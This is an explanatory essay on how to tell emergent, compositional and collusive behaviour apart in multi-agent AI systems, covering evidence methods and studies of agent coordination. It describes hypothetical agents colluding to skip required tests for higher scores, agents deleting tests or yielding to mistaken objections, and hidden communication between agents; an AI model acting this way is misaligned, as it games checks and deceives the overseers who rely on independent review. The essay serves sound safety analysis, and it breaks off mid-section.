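# Emergent, compositional and collusive behaviour in multi-component AI systems: what the terms mean and what evidence each requires

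## One outcome, several possible explanations

A multi-component AI system is a group of models, agents, tools or monitors that work on a task together. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through its tools, observing the result and planning again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, calls a system multi-agent when it contains more than one agent and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. One agent can affect another through a message, a software interface or a folder that both read and write.

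When a multi-component AI system does something unexpected, observers often call the result emergent, coordinated or collusive. Each word is a different claim about how the result came about. Two neutral terms help keep these claims separate. A component is any part of the system that someone can test separately, and system-level behaviour is what the combined system does, described without saying which component caused it.

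### A faulty program with four possible histories

Suppose a software company has one agent write code and another write tests for it, and releases whatever passes. It releases a payment program that charges a customer twice whenever the bank's reply arrives late, because the program resends the request without checking whether the first one went through. The final test report shows no failures. At least four different sequences of events could have produced this program and this report.

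The agents may have made separate errors. The writer overlooked late replies, and so did the tester, which worked from the written specification and never saw the code. Such errors are ordinary. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected programs with hard-to-expose faults and had five language models write tests from the task description alone. The tests caught about 25% of the faults, so they missed most of them without any influence from the code. *BACE* (2026), a paper on code generation, adds that wrong code can pass in such loops because the generated tests are trivial or wrong.

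A planner may instead have divided the work so that neither agent saw the whole task. In that case, it told the writer that another module would catch duplicate charges, and it told the tester to check one payment at a time. Both agents followed their instructions, but no component had the job of checking for duplicates.

Another possible explanation is that each agent adapted to the other's replies until the checks lapsed. On this account, the tester sent a test with a late reply from the bank, the writer answered that the bank never takes that long, and the tester loosened the test. A few rounds later, the tester stopped sending such tests. Experiments support parts of this explanation. When Konstantinou and colleagues asked for tests in the same conversation that already held the faulty code, detection fell to about 14%. Neither the number of tests nor the share of code they exercised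 explained the drop, and the researchers suspect that the expected results written into the tests were the cause. In that experiment, though, influence ran only one way, and a single model played both roles. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that standard coding agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints from users, but whether agents yield as readily to another agent is a guess.

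The two agents may also have arranged the outcome. Suppose the company scores both agents on tasks closed by Friday. Suppose also that the writer sends an early message proposing to leave out the late-reply tests, which company rules require, and the tester agrees. Even then, "arranged" need not imply a humanlike motive. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and they say they do not mean to imply intent.

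### Five questions behind the labels

The labels sound like rivals, but they mostly answer different questions.

| | Separate errors | Divided work | Mutual adaptation | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the failure present in the parts when tested alone? | Yes, in both | No, each meets its instructions | No | No |
| Who divided the work? | The company | The planner, leaving a gap | The company; nobody planned the lapse | The company, then the agents |
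| Does one component respond to another? | No | Not necessarily | Yes, over many rounds | Yes |
| Whose interests suffer? | The customer's | The customer's | The customer's | The customer's and the company's, while the agents' scores rise |
| Is the exchange concealed? | There is none | No | No | Possibly |

"Emergent" belongs to the top row. In the broad sense, behaviour is emergent when the combined system shows it and no component does when fairly tested alone. A narrower sense also requires that the behaviour depend on components reacting to one another rather than on a planned division of work. Researchers dispute the definition, so this is a working one. A result is compositional when someone obtains it by combining complementary contributions, each of which its component can produce alone. Components coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another beyond what shared inputs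 or shared training explain. Coordination becomes collusion when it benefits the participants and breaks a rule or works against someone entitled to their independence or loyalty. Hidden communication describes how information passes, namely in a way that an observer of the channel is not meant to recognise.

The double charge in the divided-work history is both compositional and, in the broad sense, emergent. Mutual adaptation is emergent in the narrow sense and is also coordination. If the company rewards both agents for closed tasks and relies on the tester for an independent check, that adaptation may also count as collusion, although no message proposed it. A collusive arrangement can also appear in plain text in the log, so concealment is a separate finding.

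The customer is harmed in all four columns, so harm alone can't identify collusion. What the system's owner wanted also matters. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and the intended behaviour of the system. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion is when agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where cooperation is unwanted. Under this scheme, a tester that accepts the writer's corrections may be working as intended in one company but failing as a safeguard in another.

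### What an association can show

Suppose the company reviews its past projects and finds that faulty code and gaps in the tests tend to occur together. It needs a null hypothesis, the uninteresting explanation it must rule out with the data before accepting a more interesting one. The obvious candidate is that the writer and tester err independently. If the writer errs on 20% of tasks and the tests have a matching gap on 30% (invented figures), independence predicts a faulty release on 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of tasks.

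The company's observed rate of nearly 10% could arise without any interaction between the agents. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks the writer errs 5% of the time and the tests have the gap 5% of the time; on hard ones the rates are 35% and 55%. The averages are still 20% and 30%, but the share of faulty releases is now half of (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.55), or 9.75%. Task difficulty is a common cause of both failures. Shared weights can be another because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the same flaw can recur in every running copy of an agent. The better null hypothesis is therefore independence *given* the same task and the same model.

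Mutual information measures the strength of such an association. In words, it is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, counted in bits, where one bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For two variables $X$ and $Y$:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were independent. If two fair coins are tossed separately, each of the four results has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the coins share 0 bits. If someone instead sets the second coin to match the first, only two results are possible, each with probability 1/2. The fraction for each is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2, so its logarithm is 1 and the coins share 1 bit. If the match fails one time in ten, they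 share about 0.53 bits.

Small samples inflate estimates of the measure. If two independent coins are tossed twice each, the observed frequencies give a full bit a quarter of the time, although the true value is zero. Investigators can guard against this by randomly re-pairing the observations many times and comparing the real estimate with the shuffled ones.

More fundamentally, the formula can't show why the two coins are related. It gives the same value with $X$ and $Y$ swapped, and it gives 1 bit whether someone copied the first coin onto the second, copied the second onto the first, or set both from a list. Observing the coins for longer won't separate these cases, but intervening by turning one coin over might. If that coin is still being copied onto the other, the other will change too. If both were set from a list, the other will stay as it is.

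The same problem arises with agent logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a collection of attacks on agents and found that replies from outside services had carried 84.9% of the successful ones. The benchmark's designers had delivered the attack that way in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the high share is not evidence that service replies were especially dangerous. After adjustment, the data showed no clear effect of the route in either direction. They argue more generally that labelling a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it.

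### Three ways to intervene

A solo baseline is the performance of one component given the same total resources and number of attempts as the combined system. For the payment program, the company would give one agent the whole budget for both writing and testing. If that agent releases the double-charge fault as often as the pair does, the pairing isn't needed to explain the fault.

A multi-agent system may outperform a single model only because it uses more total resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-read published comparisons and found 123 in which a multi-agent system beat one pass by a single model and for which a repeated-sampling baseline also existed. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared against several independent samples from a single model. Most of the audited studies were sceptical ones, so this proportion is not an estimate for the field. In one of the studies,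 average accuracy was 67.0% for a single run, 71.5% for a debate among five agents and 74.7% for a plain majority vote over five answers. Under the paper's rule, a gain can be credited to the group only if the baseline used at least as many resources, but a baseline that used no more than the group is enough to rule a gain out.

A solo baseline can show that a result did not require a group, but not that the group's members had no influence on each other. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with a small open model, debate was about as accurate as repeated sampling with equal compute, but it changed the answers. The debaters unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

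A channel ablation tests whether a channel, meaning any path between components, matters to a behaviour. The experimenter removes or scrambles the channel and checks whether the behaviour survives. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing communication hurt coordination more than removing memory or reasoning did, for both models tested. However, removal changes two things at once, because the receiver loses the content of the messages and also stops receiving messages at all.

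Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate the two by sending the receiver a message that the sender produced for a different problem. Their agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text, but the same reasoning applies to text. On a set of school mathematics problems, adding the channel changed one model's accuracy by only −1.00 percentage point, but this small change combined two opposed effects. A message from the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points relative to no message, and the right message recovered 5.17 of those points. Zhang and Emu also use mutual information to test whether a message encodes the correctness of the sender's answer, but they treat this as evidence about the message only. Testing whether the receiver uses the information requires changing the message while keeping everything else fixed.

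In the payment case, the experimenter would replace the writer's objections with objections from an unrelated project. If the tester then keeps its late-reply test, the content of the writer's replies mattered. If the tester still drops it, the tester may give in to any objection, or it may drop tests after a few rounds whatever the replies. Removing the replies altogether would help distinguish these two explanations.

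In replay, the experimenter takes one recorded case and runs a component again on its recorded input, with a chosen change, to measure the effect of that change. For example, the experimenter could return the tester to the round where it loosened the test, have the writer concede the point instead, and let the work continue from there.

Rerunning the whole job is a poor substitute, because language-model systems vary from run to run. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures of multi-agent systems. A fresh run reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time, compared with 80.78% for a replay that restored the recorded history up to the point of failure. Jobs that had originally succeeded also varied, with 85 of 162 reruns failing. So when a job succeeds after someone has edited a prompt, the edit may have fixed it or the success may be due to chance. *Causal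 Agent Replay* (2026) handles this by resampling a step and measuring how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts.

Replay also needs a control with no edit, and that control should be compared with the original run, not only with other replays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved copies of 24 program states and let them continue under a fixed procedure, with no language model involved. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed a fault. However, they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when simulated tools failed rarely, and in 20 when tools failed more often. The saved copies had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed the discrepancy.

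### What depends on the label

The first reason to distinguish these explanations is that they call for different repairs. If the errors were separate, the company needs a better tester, or one whose blind spots differ from the writer's. If the problem came from how the work was divided, the planner needs to give new instructions, and replacing either agent with a stronger model may not help. If the agents adapted to each other, the company can have the tester write its tests before it sees any code. If they had an arrangement, the company should examine the scores that rewarded it.

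A repair can also involve more than one part. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures that can be fixed by correcting either of two messages from those that require correcting both. In the paper's 24-case trial with language-model agents, a search that replayed one correction at a time found none of the repairs that required both corrections. An engineer who tested each agent's correction separately could wrongly conclude that neither agent was involved.

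Responsibility is harder to settle. The planner's designer bears more of it if the work was badly divided, and whoever connected the agents and set their incentives bears more if the agents adapted or made a deal. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that multi-agent failures often have several plausible attributions rather than one root cause. Hammond and colleagues say more work is needed on moral responsibility and legal liability for harms that no single AI system caused. The agents themselves can't take the blame because, as Reid and colleagues observe, dismissal and liability do not deter them.

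The label also determines what a safety test must cover, whether the case is a billing fault or the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the Hugging Face platform. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. Isolated tests can catch separate errors, but they will miss a gap between two sets of instructions, which shows up only when the assembled program runs. They will also miss adaptation, which may take many rounds to develop. To look for an arrangement, a tester has to give the agents something to gain from breaking the rule and then watch what passes between them.

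## Emergent behaviour: absent from the parts, present in the whole

Most definitions of emergence start from the idea that a whole can have properties that none of its parts have. *Types and Forms of Emergence* (Fromm, 2005), a classification for multi-agent systems, calls a property emergent if no fundamental element of the system has it. Pressure is emergent under this definition because a gas has a pressure but a single molecule does not. The average salary of a group is not emergent, because each member also has a salary. Definitions differ beyond this shared idea, so a claim of emergence can be true under one and false under another.

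Machine-learning researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that a single model gains as developers make it larger, as *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) points out. That is a separate subject because it doesn't involve a group.

### What each definition includes

In Fromm's summary, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if an investigator can derive it from the behaviour of the parts only by simulating them. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a property weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the laws that govern the parts, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from those laws even in principle. Fromm treats the two weak versions as the same, but a property can meet Bedau's definition without meeting Chalmers's. For example, a traffic engineer may fully expect a jam tonight but need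 a simulation to work out where it will form.

The concept of strong emergence is of little use for software. Anyone with the model weights, the inputs, the random numbers and a record of any outside data the system received could in principle rerun it and get the same result. Engineers often fail to foresee what a group of agents will do, but this doesn't show that the result was impossible to derive.

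Fromm's scheme has four types, which differ mainly in feedback. In Type I, the pattern in the whole does not affect the parts. This type includes machines, where a designer gives each part a fixed role, and avalanches, where one grain sets off the next. In Type II, the pattern affects the parts in turn, as when each fish steers by the shoal it helps to form. This feedback may steady the system (high prices reduce demand) or amplify a fluctuation (people buy an item because others are buying it). Type III has several feedbacks at once, as in a stock market where imitation drives a price up until the price deters buyers. Type IV is strong emergence.

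Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) apply these types to AI agents in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. Their working definition of emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that arises through interaction and nobody can deduce or explain from the individual components. Read strictly, this definition excludes the machines in Fromm's Type I, because a clockmaker can deduce what a clock will do from its gears.

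Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formula instead. A system has an emergent property when

$$\mathcal{F}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) \neq \bigwedge_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{F}(\pi_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy of agent $i$, the rule that maps its observations to actions, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the joint policy of the whole system. $\mathcal{F}$ is a test that returns true if all the behaviour meets some specification, and the right-hand side is true only if each of the $N$ agents passes by itself. So the property is emergent if the system passes when some agent fails, or fails when every agent passes.

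The formula covers the double charge in the payment program if each agent's work meets the specification on its own but the assembled program breaks it. It also covers a case that few people would call emergent. Suppose one agent can solve a task alone and its partner can't. The left-hand side is true because the pair succeeds, and the right-hand side is false because the partner fails alone, so the pair's success counts as emergent even if the first agent did all the work. The broad sense of "emergent" excludes this case because it requires that *no* component show the behaviour alone.

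Altmann and colleagues also use the word more narrowly, for cases in which every agent meets its own specification but the system violates the one its designer intended for the whole. In one of their simulations, two agents must each reach a target on the other's side of a bottleneck. The researchers train each agent separately, and each observes only its own position and that of its nearest target, so neither can take the other into account. Each agent can do its own job well, but the design doesn't specify which goes first. In this simulation and a similar one, the researchers report performance drops and potentially safety-critical failures once the agents act together.

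Hammond and colleagues define emergent agency as qualitatively different goals or capabilities that arise from the composition of innocuous independent systems or behaviours. The definition requires no mechanism beyond composition, but the result must differ in kind, so a group that does the same work faster would not qualify.

### Division of labour and the narrow sense

A clock keeps time, although none of its gears does so alone. Fromm similarly lists the function of a machine as an emergent property of its components, and the function of a software system as an emergent property of its code. By the same reasoning, when one agent writes a program and another writes its tests, the delivery of a tested program is emergent if neither agent could do both jobs. The broad sense of emergence includes this case, even though a manager who assigned the two jobs would be unlikely to call the result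 emergent.

In the broad sense, "emergent" describes nearly every successful assembly, because people combine components to get something that no component provides. The label is therefore little help in finding where an assembly went wrong. The narrow sense is more informative because it separates reactions among components from a planned division of work. An investigator can check a planned result by comparing each component's contribution with the plan, but a result produced by reactions won't be in the plan, so the investigator has to run the components together for long enough to see it happen.

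This distinction splits Fromm's Type I, because avalanches are emergent in the narrow sense and clocks are not. Some cases remain unclear. A designer may plan a loop in which the writer revises its code after every failed test. The removal of bugs is then planned, even though the agents react to each other. The same loop could also produce the unplanned lapse in testing from the payment example. Since one system can show both kinds of behaviour, the classification applies to a particular behaviour and not to the whole system.

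### From "no component did this" to "it emerged"

Observers often arrive at the label by an argument like this one:

1. No component does X alone.
2. The group did X.
3. If a group does something that no component does alone, interaction among the components produced it.
4. Therefore X emerged from the interaction.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but nobody directly observes that no component does X alone. An evaluator has only a number of solo runs in which X did not happen. In those runs, the agent may have had fewer tools, less time, a less suggestive prompt or fewer chances to do X than the agents in the group.

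Suppose each agent has a probability of 0.001 of doing something odd, such as deleting a test instead of fixing the code. Each agent then avoids it with probability 0.999. If 1,200 agents work independently, the probability that all of them avoid it is $0.999^{1200}$, or about 0.30, so the probability that at least one does it is

$$1-0.999^{1200}\approx 0.70$$

An evaluator who ran a single agent 20 times would have had a 98% chance of not seeing the behaviour. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 solo runs without an occurrence. Someone who compared 20 solo runs with one run of the 1,200-agent group would probably conclude that the group had done something new, even though every agent had the same small tendency and none of them interacted.

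Giving the solo agent 1,200 attempts makes the comparison fairer, but those attempts also have a 30% chance of never producing the behaviour. The probability that the group shows it and the solo agent does not is therefore 0.70 × 0.30, or 21%. Because one result from each condition is weak evidence, an evaluator needs to repeat both conditions and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

The calculation explains only isolated occurrences. With the same numbers, five or more of the 1,200 agents would show the behaviour in less than 1% of runs, so a larger cluster needs another explanation. Interaction between agents could explain it, but so could a shared cause. Suppose that in one run out of ten the common instructions contain an ambiguity that raises each agent's probability to 0.01, and that in the other nine the probability is zero. The average probability per agent is still 0.001, but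 the behaviour appears in about 10% of runs, and when it does, about twelve agents show it at once. Most observers would take this for coordination, even though no agent has influenced any other.

The premise that the group did X can also rest on unreported attempts. La Malfa and colleagues found that most papers on emergent behaviour in language-model systems assess it qualitatively and report the most notable cases. If a researcher watches ten long runs and reports the strangest moment, the group has had ten times as many chances as it would in one run, so the solo baseline should get the same number of chances.

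Even perfect solo tests showing that no component does X alone would not show that interaction produced X. With a planned division of work, agents can produce X together while each makes its contribution without reacting to what the others do. If the components really can't do X alone, X is emergent in the broad sense. To show that X is emergent in the narrow sense, the investigator has to change what one component receives from another and see whether X goes away.

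### Surprise is relative to the observer

Several accounts of emergence depend partly on the observer. Besides the definition based on properties, Fromm describes emergence as an effect whose cause is not immediately visible. By that description, a clock's timekeeping is emergent for a child but not for the clockmaker. Chalmers's weak emergence also depends on the observer, because what someone finds unexpected depends on what they already know. La Malfa and colleagues note that researchers also call behaviour emergent when they can't predict it from a static analysis of the agents and their environment.

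Surprise is worth recording because it shows that someone's understanding of the system was wrong, but it is poor evidence of how the behaviour arose. In the example of the 1,200 agents, an observer could be very surprised by something one agent did alone. Conversely, an outcome can depend on interaction and still be predictable from measurements on a single agent, as a study of agreement among language-model agents shows.

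### Agreement among up to 1,000 agents

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia asked whether groups of AI agents can settle on an arbitrary choice without outside direction (*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, *Science Advances*, 2026). Their preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, revised April 2025), describes the design in detail. Every agent holds one of two opinions, and each opinion starts with the same number of supporters. At each step the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory, no reward and no correct answer to find.

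The researchers had to rule out a shared preference for one opinion, which would also produce agreement. When they named the opinions "yes" and "no", models strongly preferred "yes", so a group could have become unanimous even if no agent followed the others. They used meaningless letters instead and randomly swapped them between steps. They also tried five versions of the prompt, because the original described the other agents as friends. The wording made little or no difference to the most capable models.

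In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, within an average of ten updates per agent. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement without reaching it in time. Another simulation started with 150 Llama agents and split the group by opinion whenever it failed to agree. The splitting continued until the subgroups were small enough to agree, and one subgroup of 25 agents quickly became unanimous.

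To explain the differences, the researchers measured how likely an agent is to support the first opinion, given the current split. They write the split as $m$, the number of supporters of the first opinion minus the number of supporters of the second, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means an even split. For nearly all the models, the probability closely followed an S-shaped curve:

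$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

They call $\beta$ the majority force. At $\beta=0$ the agent is equally likely to choose either opinion, and the larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably it joins the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first opinion, so that 60% support it and $m=0.2$. With $\beta=0.5$, the next agent supports it with probability 0.55, which is less than its present share, so the majority tends to shrink. With $\beta=3$, the probability is 0.77, so the majority tends to grow. The turning point is $\beta=1$, below which groups drift back towards an even split.

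A force above 1 produces a lasting majority but not necessarily unanimity. The split tends to settle where the curve reproduces it, at a value $m^*$ that satisfies

$$m^*=\tanh(\beta m^*)$$

For $\beta=1.5$ this gives $m^*\approx0.86$, or a split of about 93% to 7%. In a nearly unanimous group, each agent still dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of $N$ has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at a time. Full coordination also requires that number to fall below one, which happens when $\beta$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, the threshold given in the preprint. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time to agree grows slowly with group size above the threshold but exponentially below it, where large groups in practice never agree.

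As groups grow, the threshold rises and, for most models, the majority force falls. The point where they cross sets the limit on group size, which is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers found no crossing for Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. The figures for the largest groups are based on few runs. GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree, for example, comes from three runs at 500 agents and one at 1,000. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

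De Marzo told ScienceAlert, in *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, that every model the team tested obeys the same mathematical law, with only one number changing. The preprint reports an exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went against small majorities to some extent. The "human scale" in the preprint's title is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose because the agents only read a list and didn't maintain relationships.

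The agreement is emergent in the broad sense, because only a group can be unanimous. It is also emergent in the narrow sense, because it arises from agents following one another and no planner chose the winning letter. The tendency to follow a majority, however, is not emergent, because a single agent shows it when given a list of others' choices. Since the agents are memoryless copies of one model, the curve for one agent applies to all of them. GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree grew with group size as the formula predicts. Bedau's criterion arguably excludes the level of agreement, because a short equation gives it without a simulation, although no equation predicts which letter will win.

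Prediction from one agent works here partly because every agent sees the whole group. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, replaces each agent in a simulated society with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand language-model queries. If all agents react to the same population-wide quantity, the error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents. The error may stay constant or grow if each agent reacts only to its own neighbours, so the prediction must then also account for the pattern of connections.

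Tests of individual preferences can also wrongly predict what a group will do. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), pairs of agents independently picked a word and earned a reward if their choices matched. According to *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, whole populations in this experiment could settle on words that individual agents were unlikely to choose. This is stronger evidence of emergence in the narrow sense than convergence on a word the agents already preferred would be, because their solo choices would have predicted a different word. Still, a solo test that included histories of matches and mismatches, rather than only first choices, might have predicted the outcome.

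### The complaint that claims of emergence cannot fail

La Malfa and colleagues surveyed more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention emergent behaviour in language-model systems or related machine-learning work, and found that only a few define clear measures of it. One well-known paper on a simulated small town showed that an instruction to a single agent could set off complex behaviour in others, but it did not address emergence formally. In a study of agent societies in the game Minecraft, researchers let the system run for a long time and then described what they found interesting. La Malfa and colleagues ask whether such behaviour is emergent or simply what capable general-purpose models do in that setting. They argue that nobody can tell without a definition of emergence that some result could contradict.

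They also set out the main reply to their complaint. Researchers recognised the standard examples of emergence, such as flocks of birds, ant colonies and market crashes, by observing them. On this view, long open-ended simulations are the equivalent of fieldwork, and benchmarks miss the purpose of the simulations. This is a fair account of how a subject begins, since someone has to notice a flock before anyone can explain it. But biologists have now found simple rules for individual birds that produce the flock. A transcript of a simulated town comes with no such rules, and it may describe an outcome that one model would have produced alone.

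Their own proposal, to sort emergent behaviour by its relation to the agents' objectives, also needs a test of what each agent can do alone. In their hypothetical example, agents must maximise productivity, and one of them finds a way to exploit the reward. If that agent could have found the exploit alone, the behaviour isn't emergent even in the broad sense.

Other researchers are more confident about the evidence. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) describes existing studies as convincing support for the idea that "more is different" in populations of language models. Itkin's results give a reason to check each claim separately. He examined EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households are language-model agents that decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Its creators reported that it reproduces two regularities of real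 economies, Okun's law (unemployment rises when output falls) and the Phillips curve (which relates unemployment to inflation). Itkin found that Okun's law appears even under a policy with no behavioural content, because it follows from how the simulation adds up its totals. The Phillips curve did depend on how the agents made decisions.

Itkin's check takes little effort, and a claim of emergence can fail it. The conformity study could also have produced a negative result, since the models might have ignored the majority, as GPT-3.5 Turbo partly did. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) goes further and applies statistical tests for information that a group carries jointly. The results were positive for some models and largely null for another.

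## Measuring whether a group carries information its members do not

If a group is more than a collection of members, observing its members together should allow predictions that observing each one separately would not. Mutual information can't test this by itself, because it gives one total for the group without showing how the members contribute. Two agents that together predict an outcome may each hold the whole answer, different halves of it, or pieces that are useless until combined.

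### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the total into parts that match these possibilities. Researchers call the method partial information decomposition. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn}$$

Redundant information (Red) is available from either source alone. Unique information (Un) is available from one source but not the other. Synergy (Syn) is available only from both together. Each source by itself gives the redundant information plus its own unique information, so $I(X_1;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1$.

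The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, a logical operation that outputs 1 if its two input bits differ and 0 if they match.

| First bit | Second bit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two fair coin flips set the two input bits. Knowing either bit alone leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each gives 0 bits of information about it. Together they determine the output, so they give 1 bit. Since no part of the decomposition can be negative, the redundant and unique parts must be zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

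Most cases mix redundancy, unique information and synergy. One of Williams and Beer's examples works like a machine with three equally likely faults, A, B and C, and two alarms, one that sounds only for A and one that sounds only for B. Each alarm gives 0.92 bits of information about the fault, and together they give 1.58 bits, which is enough to identify it. The decomposition gives 0.58 bits of redundancy, a third of a bit unique to each alarm, and a third of a bit of synergy, because identifying fault C requires knowing that both alarms are silent.

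An older measure, interaction information, gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains. For the two alarms, redundancy exceeds synergy by 0.25 bits, so an investigator using this measure would miss the synergy.

### Predicting the group's own future

A group at work has no single output as a logic gate does, so *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses the group's own next state as the outcome. In one of its examples, a row of bits changes at random at every step, except that its parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) tends to stay the same. If parity persists nine times in ten, the present parity gives 0.53 bits of information about the next one, although no single bit in the row predicts anything.

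They call a feature of the whole, such as parity, causally emergent if it predicts the system's future in a way that no single part does. They prove that a system has such a feature exactly when its parts carry synergy about their joint future. The amount of synergy limits how much any feature of the whole can add, so they call it the system's emergence capacity. They say that "causal" means only predictive ability when the method is applied to observed data, so the term overstates what the method shows in that case.

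The number of terms in a full decomposition grows faster than exponentially with the number of parts. Rosas and colleagues therefore also give a shortcut, which needs a summary $V$ of the whole group, such as its total or its average:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

This macro criterion measures how well the whole predicts its own next state, then subtracts how well each of the $n$ parts predicts that state. In the exclusive-or case extended over time, two random bits have a parity that always persists. The parity predicts itself perfectly and neither bit alone predicts it at all, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

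Suppose three identical components all carry the same persistent bit. The whole again predicts 1 bit of its future, but so does each component, so the formula subtracts the same bit three times and the score is 1 − 3 = −2. This example contains no synergy, but the repeated subtraction can also hide synergy that does exist. Suppose each component also has a private bit, and the parity of the three private bits persists as well. The whole now predicts 2 bits of its future, and each component predicts only the shared bit. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, although the group carries 1 bit of synergy. A positive score is therefore evidence of synergy, but synergy may be either present or absent when the score is negative. *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers several sciences, expresses the same reservation about the method.

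Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct the score by adding back $n-1$ times the information that all the parts share. The last example then gives −1 + 2 = +1, and the three plain copies give −2 + 2 = 0, as they should. In a simulated flock of ten birds that circled in rigid formation, the correction raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66. In schools of ten real fish, it raised the score from −0.01 to 0.98. However, applying the correction in full made the rigid flock score higher than a more lifelike one, which reversed the original ranking. Sas and colleagues want more simulations before drawing a firm conclusion from that reversal.

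### Ten agents and a hidden number

Christoph Riedl applied these ideas to language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum of their guesses must equal a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents send no messages, don't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing.

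The project page for *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* shows why coordination is hard, using ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If they all guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low, and if they all move to 6, it is 60, which is too high. Agents with the same strategy will alternate between these totals forever. They succeed only if some guess higher than others, for example if five guess 5 and five guess 6.

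Riedl ran 600 games with GPT-4.1 under three prompts. The Plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The Persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt, which Riedl calls theory of mind, kept the characters and told agents to think about what others might guess and adjust their guesses to complement the group.

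The analysis starts by subtracting an equal share of the target from each guess and sorting the results into two categories, high and low. It then applies three measures:

- Pairwise synergy is the synergy that two agents' present guesses carry about their next two guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs.
- The macro criterion uses the group's error, the sum minus the target, as $V$.
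- The triplet test takes the information that three agents' guesses jointly give about the next group error, $I_3$, and subtracts what the most informative pair among them gives. The remainder is $G_3$. If the error depended on the exclusive-or of three agents' choices, no pair would predict it and $G_3$ would be 1 bit.

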